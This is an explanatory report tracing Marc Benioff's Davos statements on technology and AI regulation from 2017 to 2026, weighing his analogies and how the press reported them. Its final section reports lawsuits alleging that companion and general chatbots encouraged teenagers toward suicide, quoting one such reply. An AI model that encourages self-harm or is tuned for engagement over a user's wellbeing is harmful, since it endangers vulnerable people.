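# Marc Benioff at Davos on AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

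## What did Benioff ask for at Davos before the chatbot boom?

Marc Benioff (born 1964) is an American software entrepreneur. He worked at the database company Oracle for thirteen years, co-founded Salesforce in 1999 and is still its chief executive. In 2018 he and his wife Lynne bought *Time* magazine. He also sits on the World Economic Forum's board of trustees, so he is partly a host when he speaks at its annual meeting.

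Salesforce sells online software to other businesses, mostly for keeping track of customers and sales. It is not a social media company, and the rules Benioff first asked for would have applied mainly to other firms.

Davos is the common name for the Forum's January meeting, which takes place in the Swiss town of Davos. More than 250 political leaders and the heads of 1,000 companies came in 2019, according to Rijssenbeek (2019), in *Inequality in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Much of the week happens outside the official programme, and Pressman and Lashinsky (2018), in *Data Sheet—A Day in the Life of a Davos Man*, called it an "often byzantine maze". Forum panels are part of the programme. The Forum announces the speakers, a moderator questions them, and they can contradict one another. Television channels also conduct their own interviews in the town that week, usually with nobody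 else present to object. Press reports tend to describe both as "at Davos". News organisations can also help develop panels, as CNBC and The New York Times did for the Forum's 2018 panel on trust in technology, according to the Forum's session page, *In Technology We Trust?* (2018).

### Facebook and cigarettes

At Davos in January 2017, Benioff warned about AI but did not ask for rules. He said AI would create "digital refugees", tens of millions of people who would lose their jobs to it. When the moderator asked what should be done for them, he suggested training and "multi-stakeholder dialogues" among companies, governments and charities, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He also said, "There is no clear path forward."

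By the following January he wanted governments to act, though on social media and the large technology companies. He argued for this on a Forum panel and in a CNBC interview, both on 23 January 2018. Bach (2018) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes* that, when asked in the interview how government should regulate Facebook, he answered "exactly the same way that you regulated the cigarette industry".

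Benioff argued roughly that technology has addictive qualities, as cigarettes do, and that product designers are working to strengthen them. Governments set a smoking age and limit how companies promote cigarettes because they are addictive and bad for people. According to NBC Boston, he pointed out in the same interview that no such rules exist for social media. He wanted governments to step in and "rein that back".

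The argument depends mostly on the claim about design. Many products are hard to put down, but deliberately engineering one to be compulsive gives a regulator a fairly good reason to single it out. The claim about harm is weaker, and Benioff himself seems to have been unsure of it. He said that cigarettes are "not good for you" and compared social media to them, but he also said, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, that governments should tell the public whether using social media does them good or harm. If that question was still open, the tobacco model was premature, since governments restricted smoking because of evidence that it kills.

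A common objection to the cigarette analogy is that many people need digital technology for their jobs, so they cannot give it up entirely, as a smoker can give up cigarettes. This objection applies to Benioff's description of "technology" in general as addictive, but much less to a rule for Facebook's news feed, which few people need for work. Benioff tended to draw the analogy broadly, which makes it weaker.

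On the panel, he instead drew a comparison with banks. Ten years earlier, he said, they had praised collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold on to investors) and credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default) as good for the economy while regulators "weren't paying attention". He concluded that government "needs to come in and point 'True North'", according to *Davos*, Marlow's (2018) report for the Telegraph. He also told the audience, "I don't think it's so unlike the cigarette industry," as quoted in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper.

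Benioff's comparisons to tobacco and the banks call for different rules. Tobacco companies knowingly sell a harmful product, which an age limit or an advertising ban can address. The banks, as Benioff told the story, had products that had grown too complicated and that nobody was watching, a problem that requires supervisors with access to a company's books and systems. He thought technology companies had reached the same point. Verdict quotes him as saying that some of their technology was so powerful that "even these companies don't understand how it's being used in nefarious ways". Benioff did not choose between the two approaches. Both comparisons reflected his view that executives were abdicating their responsibility. "When CEOs don't take responsibility, someone has to," he said, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Salesforce CEO calls for heightened regulation and leadership changes among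 tech giants*.

The other panellists gave him partial support. Martin Sorrell, then head of the advertising group WPP, agreed that the biggest technology firms needed regulating. Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive of Uber, asked regulators to be harsh in holding chief executives to account. Ruth Porat, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, talked instead about what Google was doing for the life sciences. When someone proposed more transparency, Rachel Botsman, an academic who writes about trust, replied, "You've given up on trust if you need transparency." The Quartz report *Tech leaders are starting to say they welcome regulation* (2018) noted that the panel offered few specifics about how to regulate the industry. This was true of Benioff too, who had described the attitude regulators should take and named some industries as models, but had not proposed a statute, agency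 or penalty.

Benioff said that when AI "becomes more dominant" and these technologies start to affect jobs, "that's when you're going to start to see more government regulation". This was a prediction. He probably wanted such regulation, given the rest of what he said that day, but he asked for nothing on AI in particular. AFP's *'Job-killing' robots, AI under scrutiny in Davos* (2018) reported that he "called plainly for more regulation of the sector", meaning technology as a whole.

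He was more specific later that year, away from Davos. In a CNN interview recorded at Dreamforce, Salesforce's own conference, he said that he did not trust the industry to regulate itself and that the United States needed a national privacy law. According to Salesforce's summary, he also cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as an example of governments protecting consumers. He had now named a law that a legislature could copy, though it concerned personal data. A similar US law would have applied to Salesforce too.

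### "A crisis of trust" and "a new human right"

When Benioff returned to Davos in January 2019, he spoke more about the conduct of chief executives than about the duties of governments. "We are navigating through a crisis of trust," he told CNBC. He said executives who were abusing their products or the data they collected had to realize that they could no longer do so. He expected more such damage "as AI gets further unleashed", and warned that the public backlash against technology companies, the "techlash", could grow "if CEOs don't make change now".

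In that warning about AI, Benioff asked executives to behave better. He had said something similar at an IBM conference, where, according to ITPro's *Marc Benioff*, he urged companies to work together on "guardrails" for AI. The CNBC remarks come from Salesforce's own digest of the interview, which could have left out a call for legislation.

The more famous remark followed on 23 January, at a press conference with Iván Duque, then president of Colombia. Duque announced that Colombia would open a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the Forum's term for the joint advance of AI, biotechnology and connected devices) in Medellín. Benioff praised the centre and called AI "a new human right" that, in Salesforce's account, everyone needs to have access to.

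His reason was that only a few countries and companies had the best AI. He said those who had it would be "smarter", "healthier" and "richer", and their warfare would be more advanced. Pulse Nigeria quotes him as saying that those without it would be "weaker and poorer, less educated and sicker". He linked this to San Francisco, where great technology companies stood beside severe homelessness. VentureBeat, a technology news site, also read the remark as being about benefits spreading unevenly.

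Calling AI a human right implies a different role for government than comparing social media to cigarettes. Government's job with a product like tobacco is to keep some people away from it and discourage the rest, while its job with a human right is to get it to everyone. Benioff could consistently want less social media and more AI, but someone who heard only the 2019 remark would not have guessed that he wanted AI restricted by law. He also said that week, in contrast to the cigarette argument, that "technology is never good or bad" and that what matters is what people do with it.

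The centre is the best evidence that he had some kind of AI rules in mind. The Forum's network of centres, headquartered in San Francisco, designs and pilots policies for new technologies with governments and companies. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), it had helped Rwanda write its drone regulation and was preparing guidelines for government use of AI, which the United Kingdom would pilot. By backing the network's expansion, Benioff was supporting work on AI policy. But the companies concerned help write the policy drafts, which governments may adopt or ignore, so supporting this work falls well short of asking a legislature to bind those companies.

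No account of Benioff's week at Davos in 2019 has him calling for the regulation of AI. His remarks on AI were about unequal access to it and the behaviour of executives, while his calls for regulation in 2018 were about technology companies in general. The record is incomplete, however, because the Forum offers no playback of *Digital Trust and Transformation* (2019), his session on 24 January with its founder, Klaus Schwab. CECP, a coalition of chief executives, quotes one line from the session, about data privacy and whether other companies will join "the trust revolution".

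Others at the meeting were already asking for AI rules. ETCentric's *At Davos, a Call for Worldwide Oversight of Tech, Including AI* (2019) reports that Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, included ethical standards for AI among the things that international oversight should cover. Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba warned that misuse of AI could lead to military conflict. In the same report, which the transport journal AJOT carried, Benioff talks about companies' duties to their communities and the state of the oceans.

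### Section 230

Benioff first made the demand he would repeat at Davos in 2026 in New York, in the autumn of 2019. It concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law under which an online service is generally not liable for what other people post on it. If a user libels someone on a message board, the victim can sue the user but usually not the board. The Internet Association, a trade group that defended the law, stressed that it also protects services when they moderate and delete harmful material. The two protections are linked, and a German Marshall Fund policy paper (2019) that favoured some reform warned that platforms may stop moderating if the law makes it too risky.

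The shield does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property infringement, and in 2018 Congress withdrew it from websites that knowingly let sexual predators use them. In 2019 a federal appeals court also refused to apply it to Amazon after a defective dog leash from a third-party seller blinded a woman in one eye.

Fortune magazine dates Benioff's criticism of Section 230 to 2019, and *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (Angelo, 2026) adds that he has repeatedly called for the law's abolition. At a dinner for business journalists on 16 October 2019, he said Section 230 gave "a lot of air cover to a lot of organizations", according to Next TV's *'Time' Owner Benioff*. He wanted the law to treat Facebook as a publisher, like *Time*, and said "absolutely" when asked whether the company should be broken up. He called Section 230 "the most dangerous law on the books right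 now", as Techdirt (2019) reported, and repeated on Twitter that it had to go.

Benioff's proposal is weakest against propaganda, the subject of his complaint, because most propaganda is lawful speech in the United States. Daphne Keller, an expert on internet liability at Stanford University, told Roberts (2019), in *Big tech's favorite legal shield is in danger*, that repeal would bar only a very small portion of the "bad" content on Facebook, because the First Amendment protects the rest. Stanford CIS's *As Marc Benioff Calls For A Better World* quotes her as saying that leaving the courts to work out new rules would be "catastrophic", since years of uncertainty would hurt small firms, which cannot afford to litigate, more than large ones, which can.

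Victims of sex trafficking had sued Salesforce because traffickers had used its software, and the company's lawyers had invoked Section 230 in its defence. Roberts remarked that some critics of the law hate it "except when it suits them". Using that defence does not refute Benioff's position, because lawyers have a duty to use whatever defence the law allows, but it fits poorly with his statement at the dinner that companies "can't wash their hands of what people do with their products". Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suspected that some companies attacked Section 230 to hurt rivals while having nothing to lose themselves. That explanation is less likely for Salesforce, which stood to lose a defence it had used in court.

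At the same dinner, Benioff came closest that year to calling for AI regulation. He told the audience that AI, social media and some other technologies now needed far tighter controls, though reporter Steven Rosenbush paraphrased this remark in The Wall Street Journal's *Reporter's Notebook* (2019) and did not quote it. In the exchanges that Rosenbush printed verbatim, Benioff's example of AI was a drone that spotted a great white shark near a children's surfing camp, and his example of control was Salesforce's own office of ethical and humane use. He said, "We have to guide the technology," but did not say that this should be done by law.

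At Davos in January 2020, executives other than Benioff called for AI rules. *Big Tech's calls for more regulation offers a chance* (Kharpal, 2020) reported that Sundar Pichai of Google wanted "sensible regulation" of AI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft wanted global rules. Kharpal suspected that large companies saw regulation as a way to increase their power. In the selection of remarks that Salesforce (2020) published, Benioff spoke about the death of shareholder capitalism, planting a trillion trees and retraining a billion workers. The selection also includes a call for privacy regulation in the United States, but it doesn't name the speaker, who may not have been Benioff because Salesforce had two chief executives at the time. Benioff eventually compared AI itself to social media, and by 2026 he was explicitly asking for AI regulation, Quartz reported.

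## What did he mean by an AI "Hiroshima moment"?

Benioff made the Hiroshima comparison in an interview with the Associated Press in July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Salesforce CEO shares predictions for AI and future of work* includes the full exchange and shows that the interviewer raised nuclear weapons first, asking whether AI was on the scale of the development of nuclear bombs in the Second World War. Benioff replied that technologies are never good or bad in themselves, as he had said at Davos in 2019. He added, "Nobody wants a Hiroshima moment to understand how dangerous AI is." He said companies, governments, charities and others would have to write guidelines together.

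With the words "to understand," Benioff presents a Hiroshima moment, in this first version, as a disaster that teaches people what a technology can do. He hoped they could learn it some other way. His sentence is mainly about when people come to understand AI and barely indicates what kind of disaster he had in mind.

He came nearer to describing one in his next answer, about the speed of change since ChatGPT. He expected AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as converse) that would be "quite alive and aware" and "taking actions without our knowledge". Such agents could do damage, but Benioff did not say so. He said that nobody was ready for them because nobody had any experience of them, and that in many cases they would extend the work people already do.

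Business Today's *Salesforce CEO says nobody wants a Hiroshima moment* (2023) reported that, according to Benioff, "authorities must come up with guidelines". He had wanted companies to help write them, so the article turned a joint project into a demand on governments. Some coverage of his 2024 panel changed his meaning in a similar way.

### The panel of 18 January 2024

Benioff repeated the phrase at Davos on a World Economic Forum panel about technology that Fareed Zakaria of CNN moderated. The other speakers were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Julie Sweet, who runs the consulting firm Accenture; Albert Bourla of the drug company Pfizer; and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister. The Forum's session page, *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024), lists safety, human interaction and trust as the themes. The Forum also published a transcript made by speech-recognition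 software, so individual words may be wrong.

Zakaria first asked Benioff what human beings would be best at in a world of AI. Benioff talked mostly about trust. He said AI models still "lie", meaning they confidently state false things, which the industry calls hallucination. At dinner the night before, an AI had told his party that one of the guests sat on the board of a hospital, and she said she didn't. "We have to cross the bridge of trust," he said. He said this was why technology leaders had met with government ministers at the UK AI Safety Summit a couple of months earlier.

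He then said that social media had been a "shit show" for a decade and that "we don't want that in our AI industry". He wanted a "good healthy partnership" with regulators, which was gentler, at least in tone, than his 2018 call for governments to regulate Facebook like cigarettes.

Benioff brought up Hiroshima later, in answer to a different question. Zakaria had asked Altman why people like Elon Musk were wrong to fear "the technology ruling over us", which he distinguished from bad people misusing it. After Altman replied, Zakaria asked Benioff what he thought about "this whole question". Benioff mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the films *Minority Report* and *WarGames*. He then turned to Salesforce for a few minutes. He described a Gucci call centre where 300 operators used Einstein, the company's AI, and where revenue had risen 30%. He also promised that Salesforce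 did not train its AI on customers' data, and listed the company's core values.

Benioff returned to the danger, saying that AI "could go really wrong" and that he didn't want people to get hurt. He said this was why there had been a Safety Summit and why everyone was talking about trust. He did not want "a Hiroshima moment", because "we've seen technology go really wrong and we saw Hiroshima". "We want to make sure that we've got our head around this now," he said, and he thought that conversations like this one, "this governance" and clarity about "our core values" were important for that. The passage is about a hundred of the nearly 1,800 words that Digital Watch's *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024), an automatic record of the session, attributes to him.

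He did not say how AI could cause a catastrophe. He did not mention weapons, engineered diseases or cyberattacks, and the three films he cited each show a different danger. HAL kills the crew it serves, the computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war, and the police in *Minority Report* arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The only real-life AI failure he described was the mistake about the hospital board.

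He also did not name a rule, although the European Union's AI Act was an obvious example. The EU had reached a political deal on the act in December, and one of the legislators who had worked on it was in Davos talking about AI and elections, according to The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024).

The analogy doesn't fit very well either. The bomb at Hiroshima did what its builders intended, and a government decided to drop it. Taken literally, the comparison is a warning about what states may do on purpose. The remedy for that would be something like arms control, and a partnership between software companies and their regulators would do little about it. Zakaria had asked about nearly the opposite danger, a technology that escapes human control. Benioff probably had neither danger specifically in mind. In 2023 he had also spoken of getting "our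 heads around" the consequences of AI, and in both years he seems to have worried that people would take the danger seriously only after something terrible had happened.

Benioff's remedy, "trust", is ambiguous because he used the word for several things. He used it to mean both the reliability of an AI's answers and the public's confidence in the industry. Trust was also first on his list of Salesforce's values, and the company called the part of its product that protects customers' data a "trust layer". The Washington Post noted that Salesforce and IBM had covered the streets of Davos with advertisements for trustworthy AI. Benioff may well have been sincere, but his answer to the risk of catastrophe sounded a lot like his company's advertising.

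### Hunt's light touch and Altman's gradual release

Hunt was clearer about what he wanted. Asked whether government should regulate AI to make it trustworthy, he said regulation should be "light touch", since otherwise "you can kill the golden goose before it has a chance to grow". He said a country might miss out on getting a vaccine within a month of the next pandemic instead of a year, and on better public services for less tax. He thought governments should be humble about AI because nobody knew where it would lead.

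This argument works for harms that a government can correct afterwards. It works less well for the danger Hunt named, that a "rogue actor" might use AI to build nuclear weapons, because the first failure could be catastrophic. Hunt did say that governments should stay alert to the guardrails they would need. He could have wanted strict rules for that one case and few for the rest without contradicting himself, but he did not discuss this.

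Altman defended what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases its systems step by step while they are still limited, so that people get used to them and institutions have time to work out how to regulate them, while OpenAI adjusts its approach as it learns. Of the ideas on the panel, this one most directly addresses Benioff's worry, since people would learn about the danger from small failures before a large one happened. That depends on the early failures resembling the later ones. Altman gave some reason to doubt that they would when he said he did not expect the current techniques for aligning AI with human values to "scale all the way to much more powerful systems".

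He also said the question of who decides on those values was harder than the technical one. Benioff wanted companies to use AI "with the right values" but did not say whose. The only values he had listed were Salesforce's: trust, customer success, innovation, equality and sustainability.

Bourla made the plainest call for rules. He said, "I think we need regulations," and wanted a balance between guarding against bad actors and letting scientists work. Sweet talked mainly about controls inside companies. She said every use of AI at Accenture goes through a risk assessment, and she expected all responsible companies to do the same within one to two years.

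Nobody asked Benioff what an AI Hiroshima would look like. Zakaria next picked up on Benioff's remarks about customer data and asked Altman about The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Three versions in the press

NBC Bay Area led with the danger. After quoting Altman on the limits of his models, it said that "things took an even darker turn" and reported the Hiroshima remark. It also interviewed Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at the Markkula Center, who said the phrase makes most people think of the military. She worried that less dramatic problems, such as bias and the loss of privacy, would get too little attention.

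The Ukrainian business site Mind took the remark as reassurance. Its article *Mark Benioff* said the industry was already developing security protocols for AI to avoid a Hiroshima moment. Mind's quotations differ from the transcript, perhaps because they were translated into Ukrainian and back. In the transcript, Benioff wants to be sure that "we've got our head around this now", which is about understanding AI, but Mind quotes him as wanting to be sure that "we are already in control". He had not claimed that we understood AI or controlled it.

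*Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI can't be 'bad' like social media* (Business Insider, 2024) presents the panel as a call for regulation. It opens by stating that Benioff "says AI needs to be regulated to win the public's trust", and it does not mention Hiroshima. Digital Watch's automatic summary goes further and attributes to him the view that regulation is "necessary to prevent chaos". He said neither of these things in the transcript. The Forum's own account of the day, *Davos 2024 Day 4* (Markovitz, 2024), puts Hunt's light-touch approach first and does not mention Benioff.

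The transcript best supports a modest version of the second reading. Benioff thought AI could do terrible harm and that efforts already under way, mainly the summit and discussions like the panel, could prevent it. He did not mention any security protocols. Nor did he mention regulators in the Hiroshima answer, where the nearest word he used was "governance". He expressed his wish for a partnership with regulators in his first answer, about trust and social media. It is fair to infer from that wish that he wanted regulation, since a partnership needs regulators who do something, but the claim that he wanted it in order to prevent an AI Hiroshima combines two separate answers.

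His interviews that week give the regulation reading somewhat more support. *Salesforce CEO* (Keenan, 2024) reports that he told Yahoo Finance, "We need the governance around AI," and said that AI lies and is "built on stolen data". Keenan describes this as a call for coordinated regulatory oversight, though the phrase is Keenan's, not Benioff's. According to the same article, Benioff also argued that equal access to AI should be a basic human right, much as he had in 2019. This is compatible with his comparison of AI to an atomic bomb a few days apart if governance comes first, but that makes it more important to know what the governance would be.

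He was most specific about money. That Tuesday he told Bloomberg that AI companies had stolen their training data and should standardise payments to treat content creators fairly, according to the South China Morning Post's *Davos 2024* (2024). This was a request to companies, and he had an interest in it because he owned *Time*, which was negotiating a licence with OpenAI.

### Digital labour, January 2025

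By the next meeting, Salesforce was selling Agentforce, its AI agents for businesses, and Benioff talked mostly about them. He said in Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* that today's chief executives would be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings". Fortune (2025) reported the prediction and commented that robots were "coming for your job". Benioff preferred to speak of "digital labor" that works alongside people.

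In an interview for CNN's *Quest Means Business* (2025), Richard Quest asked Benioff how he would avoid failing workers displaced by agents. Benioff agreed that technology has "labor implications" and said that "no one is going to stop technology". He said Salesforce received 36,000 customer support queries a week and that agents had cut the number needing a person from 10,000 to 5,000, so he could move support staff into other jobs. He recommended retraining and education, and pointed to what Salesforce was already doing.

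On 23 January he sat on another Forum panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The World Economic Forum's session page, *Technology in the World*, lists misinformation, job displacement and the erosion of privacy among the risks for discussion. In the unofficial transcript, Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), Benioff said nothing about the risks of AI or about rules for it. He praised the AI agent in the Forum's app, which he said was 95% accurate, and the agents at a Canadian bank. He spent the rest of his time on forests and ocean plastic, and named two United Nations treaties that he wanted, one on the high seas and one on plastics.

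The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, had asked Benioff about changing a successful company and about the climate, but not directly about safety. Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber raised the consequences of AI errors unprompted, though. Amodei guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and feared what a dictatorship could do with it. "I'm not sure it's gonna go right," he said. Ruth Porat of Google wanted regulation that favoured innovation and "doesn't put sand in the gears".

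Benioff's silence partly reflected the mood of the meeting. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) reports that talk there had moved from doom scenarios to practical effects. But Benioff was also now selling agents, the technology that he had expected in 2023 to take actions without people's knowledge. He wanted only one change in technology law that week, which he raised when Quest mentioned TikTok. He said that it would be "a great thing for the world" to abolish Section 230 and hold social media companies accountable.

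## What was the "suicide coaches" charge, and does the record support it?

In 2024 Benioff feared that AI could go badly wrong. By January 2026 he thought it had, and he said chatbots had talked children into killing themselves. He made this charge on a web show on 14 January and returned to the subject at Davos the following week, in interviews with CNBC and Bloomberg and on a Forum panel.

The web show was TBPN, a technology talk show. Benioff spent most of his appearance demonstrating Slackbot, the AI assistant in Salesforce's messaging product Slack. He also described a report he had seen on CBS's *60 Minutes* about Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. These are designed for personal or emotional conversation and often speak as a character. "That's the worst thing I've ever seen in my life," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Marc Benioff says a documentary about Character.AI's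 effects on children*, a digest of a Business Insider article.

The phrase comes from the CNBC interview on Tuesday 20 January, when Benioff said that people had seen something "pretty horrific" that year, "which is these AI models became suicide coaches". The excerpts in Haute Lifestyle's *Meta Chief Joel Kaplan, Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff, Speak with Becky Quick* also include "There has to be some regulation." The San Francisco news site SFGATE printed a longer quotation, reproduced in Briefly's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff calls out AI models as 'suicide coaches'*, which shows that he was again relying on *60 Minutes*. He called Character.AI's product "unregulated, untruthful, kind of untethered".

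At the panel on economic growth the same day, the moderator, Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg, asked Benioff where he saw the biggest opportunity for growth. He began with forecasts that the American economy might grow by 5 or 6% and called AI "a magical technology". He then said there was "one critical thing" to discuss, and that "we saw models this year coach kids into suicide". He again named Character.AI and *60 Minutes*, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026).

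He also spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg in Davos. The summary in Bloomberg's *Marc Benioff Talks AI Regulation* is more cautious than his words to CNBC. According to the summary, he asked for regulation after "several documented cases of suicide linked to the emerging technology".

### How the press combined the remarks

Many headlines, including Newser's *Salesforce Chief Blasts AI 'Suicide Coaches'* (2026), took the phrase from CNBC. Fortune instead used a question from the panel about whether growth matters more than "our kids", and Conor Cawley's Tech.co report, *Salesforce CEO*, led with the call for regulation.

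Several reports conflated Benioff's CNBC interview with the panel that Lacqua moderated. Bizcommunity's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation following “suicide coaches” deaths* says he used the phrase in the interview. But Press Portal's repost of that article, *Salesforce CEO Warns Lives Are At Risk Without Immediate AI Regulation* (2026), says he said it to CNBC's Sara Eisen "during a panel discussion" and gives the title of Lacqua's panel, which Eisen was not on. Quartz made a milder version of the mistake, printing lines from the interview and the panel together as if they came from one speech.

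Enterprise AI World's *Calls for AI Regulation are Heard at the World Economic Forum* reports that Benioff told the panel's audience that "if this large language model coaches this child into suicide", the company is not responsible. (A large language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, the technology behind chatbots.) The quotation is not in the transcript. Quartz also prints it, but doesn't say where he said it. He may have said it in one of the interviews, since the wording is close to his other remarks that week. Enterprise AI World also describes three of the panellists as audience members. Angelo listed the same three as panellists in Fortune, and both lists leave out Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, so the Enterprise AI World report may well derive from Fortune's rather than from the session.

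The transcript has its own errors. It renders the insurer Axa as "Accent", and it attributes to Lacqua a joke that Section 230 is the one law technology companies love. Benioff had made almost the same joke on TBPN six days earlier, so he probably made this one too. A program that mislabels speakers could also drop a sentence, but it is less likely to have dropped one this striking without leaving a trace.

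Sources disagree on who interviewed him for CNBC. Haute Lifestyle, whose text looks like a CNBC press release, names Becky Quick. SFGATE, Bizcommunity and Audacy's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation to prevent suicides* name Eisen, but the last two misspell her first name in the same way and may share a source. CNBC's release for 21 January (CNBC, 2026) does not list Benioff among that day's guests, so it does not settle the question.

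These mistakes don't misrepresent what he believed, since he made the same accusation on the panel in slightly different words. But they obscure the fact that he made it there in front of an Alphabet executive, who could answer him. Alphabet's subsidiary Google was a defendant in the Character.AI cases.

### Why he thought the models fail

Benioff gave his fullest explanation on the panel. He said that large language models are so responsive that people think they are dealing with a human, but that they are also "incredibly inaccurate" and that most computer scientists do not fully understand how the models work. They also lack what he called context: "They don't have childhood. They don't have friends." He described himself as "a bit of a large language model", choosing one word after another as he spoke, but said he had grown up near San Francisco, had friends and had a relationship with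 his creator. Without these things, he said, a model has only "a kind of simulated intelligence".

A chatbot's encouragement of suicide presumably has more influence on a teenager who half believes the chatbot is a person. And because companies cannot fully explain their models' behaviour, they cannot promise parents that a model will never encourage a child to die.

Inaccuracy explains much less, because a chatbot could get every fact right and still encourage suicide. Benioff's 2024 example of an AI "lie" was a different kind of problem, a false statement about who sat on a hospital board.

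The point about context is weaker still. In computing, "context" usually means the information a model has in front of it when it answers, and Benioff was selling that. On TBPN he had argued that Slackbot was better than other assistants because it could draw on a company's own messages and customer records, according to TBPN Digest's *Marc Benioff on AgentForce, Slackbot, and why AI companies must be held* (2026). More context of this kind would not obviously make a companion chatbot safer, because a chatbot that knew more about a lonely teenager might recognise a crisis sooner but might also become harder to stop using.

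Benioff left out the companies' incentives, which is odd because his 2018 case against social media was based on the claim that designers made it addictive on purpose. Dario Amodei of Anthropic brought up incentives on CNBC the next day, while explaining why his company sells mainly to businesses. He said companies that build AI for consumers are "trying to be as engaging as possible". He was not talking about suicide, and he was praising his own business model, but a company's decision to design a product that keeps people talking seems a more likely source of danger than the product's lack of a childhood.

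Benioff did compare AI with social media in another way, telling CNBC that "fully unregulated" social media had done damage in many countries and that the same thing was now happening with AI. He had warned of this at Davos two years earlier. "Fully unregulated" is an exaggeration, since the European data protection law he praised in 2018 applies to social media companies. He also acknowledged on the panel that some governments had since barred children below a certain age from using social media.

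The comparison arguably understates his case against chatbots. On social media, another user usually writes the harmful message and the company displays or recommends it, whereas a chatbot company's own system composes the message. If the families' accounts are right, the product is more closely connected to the harm than it was in most complaints about Facebook.

### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

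In CBS News' *Character.AI*, a preview of the *60 Minutes* report, the parents of a girl who died by suicide say that the company's chatbots led her down a "dark and sexually explicit path". The preview attributes this claim to the parents, but Benioff told CNBC that the report was "pretty well-documented" and described the coaching as a fact. According to Briefly's digest of the SFGATE article, the report covered the suicides of two teenagers whose families had sued the company.

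The case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died in February 2024, went furthest in court. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida that October. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life and had held sexualised conversations with him. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, which would have made it harder to establish how much the chatbot contributed.

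One exchange comes close to what Benioff meant by coaching. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that the boy voiced a fear that was holding him back, and that the chatbot first told him not to talk that way, then said this was not a good reason "not to go through with it". The reply is muddled, but no responsible adult would have said the second part to a child.

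Garcia blamed Character.AI as much as its chatbot. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had rushed the product out, marketed it as safe for children of 12 and older, and allowed "sexual grooming, suicide encouragement, and the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy" on its platform. Character.AI replied that it had safeguards against self-harm. Google denied any responsibility and said the two companies were independent, according to The Decoder's *US court allows lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over teenager's suicide*.

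The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she allowed claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability, which is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the suit a novel case on what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product.

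This ruling was legally important, but it is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death. Conway had not heard the evidence. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Even on that assumption, Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because none of the conduct Garcia alleged was "outrageous" enough. She also dismissed the claims against Alphabet.

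No jury heard the case. In early January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and four other families. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The Florida court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days, which ran into April, to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. The settlement does not show who was right, because companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones to save money or avoid publicity.

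Benioff spoke about two weeks after the companies settled. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, was on his panel. She agreed that children needed protection, but neither she nor Benioff nor Lacqua mentioned that Google had been a defendant.

### ChatGPT and "AI models" in general

Families have also accused OpenAI, so the charge against "AI models" does not rest on Character.AI alone. That would be unfair, because most AI models do not play romantic partners for teenagers. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine, of California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and wrongful death. Their son Adam had died that April after what their lawyer called "months of encouragement from ChatGPT", Quartz reported. OpenAI has denied in court that it was to blame. When Benioff spoke, no court had ruled on the Raines' claims, and OpenAI, unlike Character.AI in Garcia's case, had not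 settled.

The Raine case matters to Benioff's wording because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, recipes and office work. If the Raines' account is correct, the danger extends beyond products that imitate a friend or lover.

Enterprise AI World set Benioff's remarks beside a much larger figure. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users each week have conversations showing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This figure counts users who show signs of being suicidal, many of whom may have been so before they used ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has put in danger, since it would include someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line as well as someone whom it encouraged to die. Nor does it show whether suicidal thinking is more common among ChatGPT's users than among similar people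 who don't use it.

To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the chatbot replied, what happened to the users afterwards, and how people in similar distress fared without a chatbot. The figure does show how much the quality of the replies matters, since bad answers in only one in a hundred of these cases would still reach more than 10,000 people a week.

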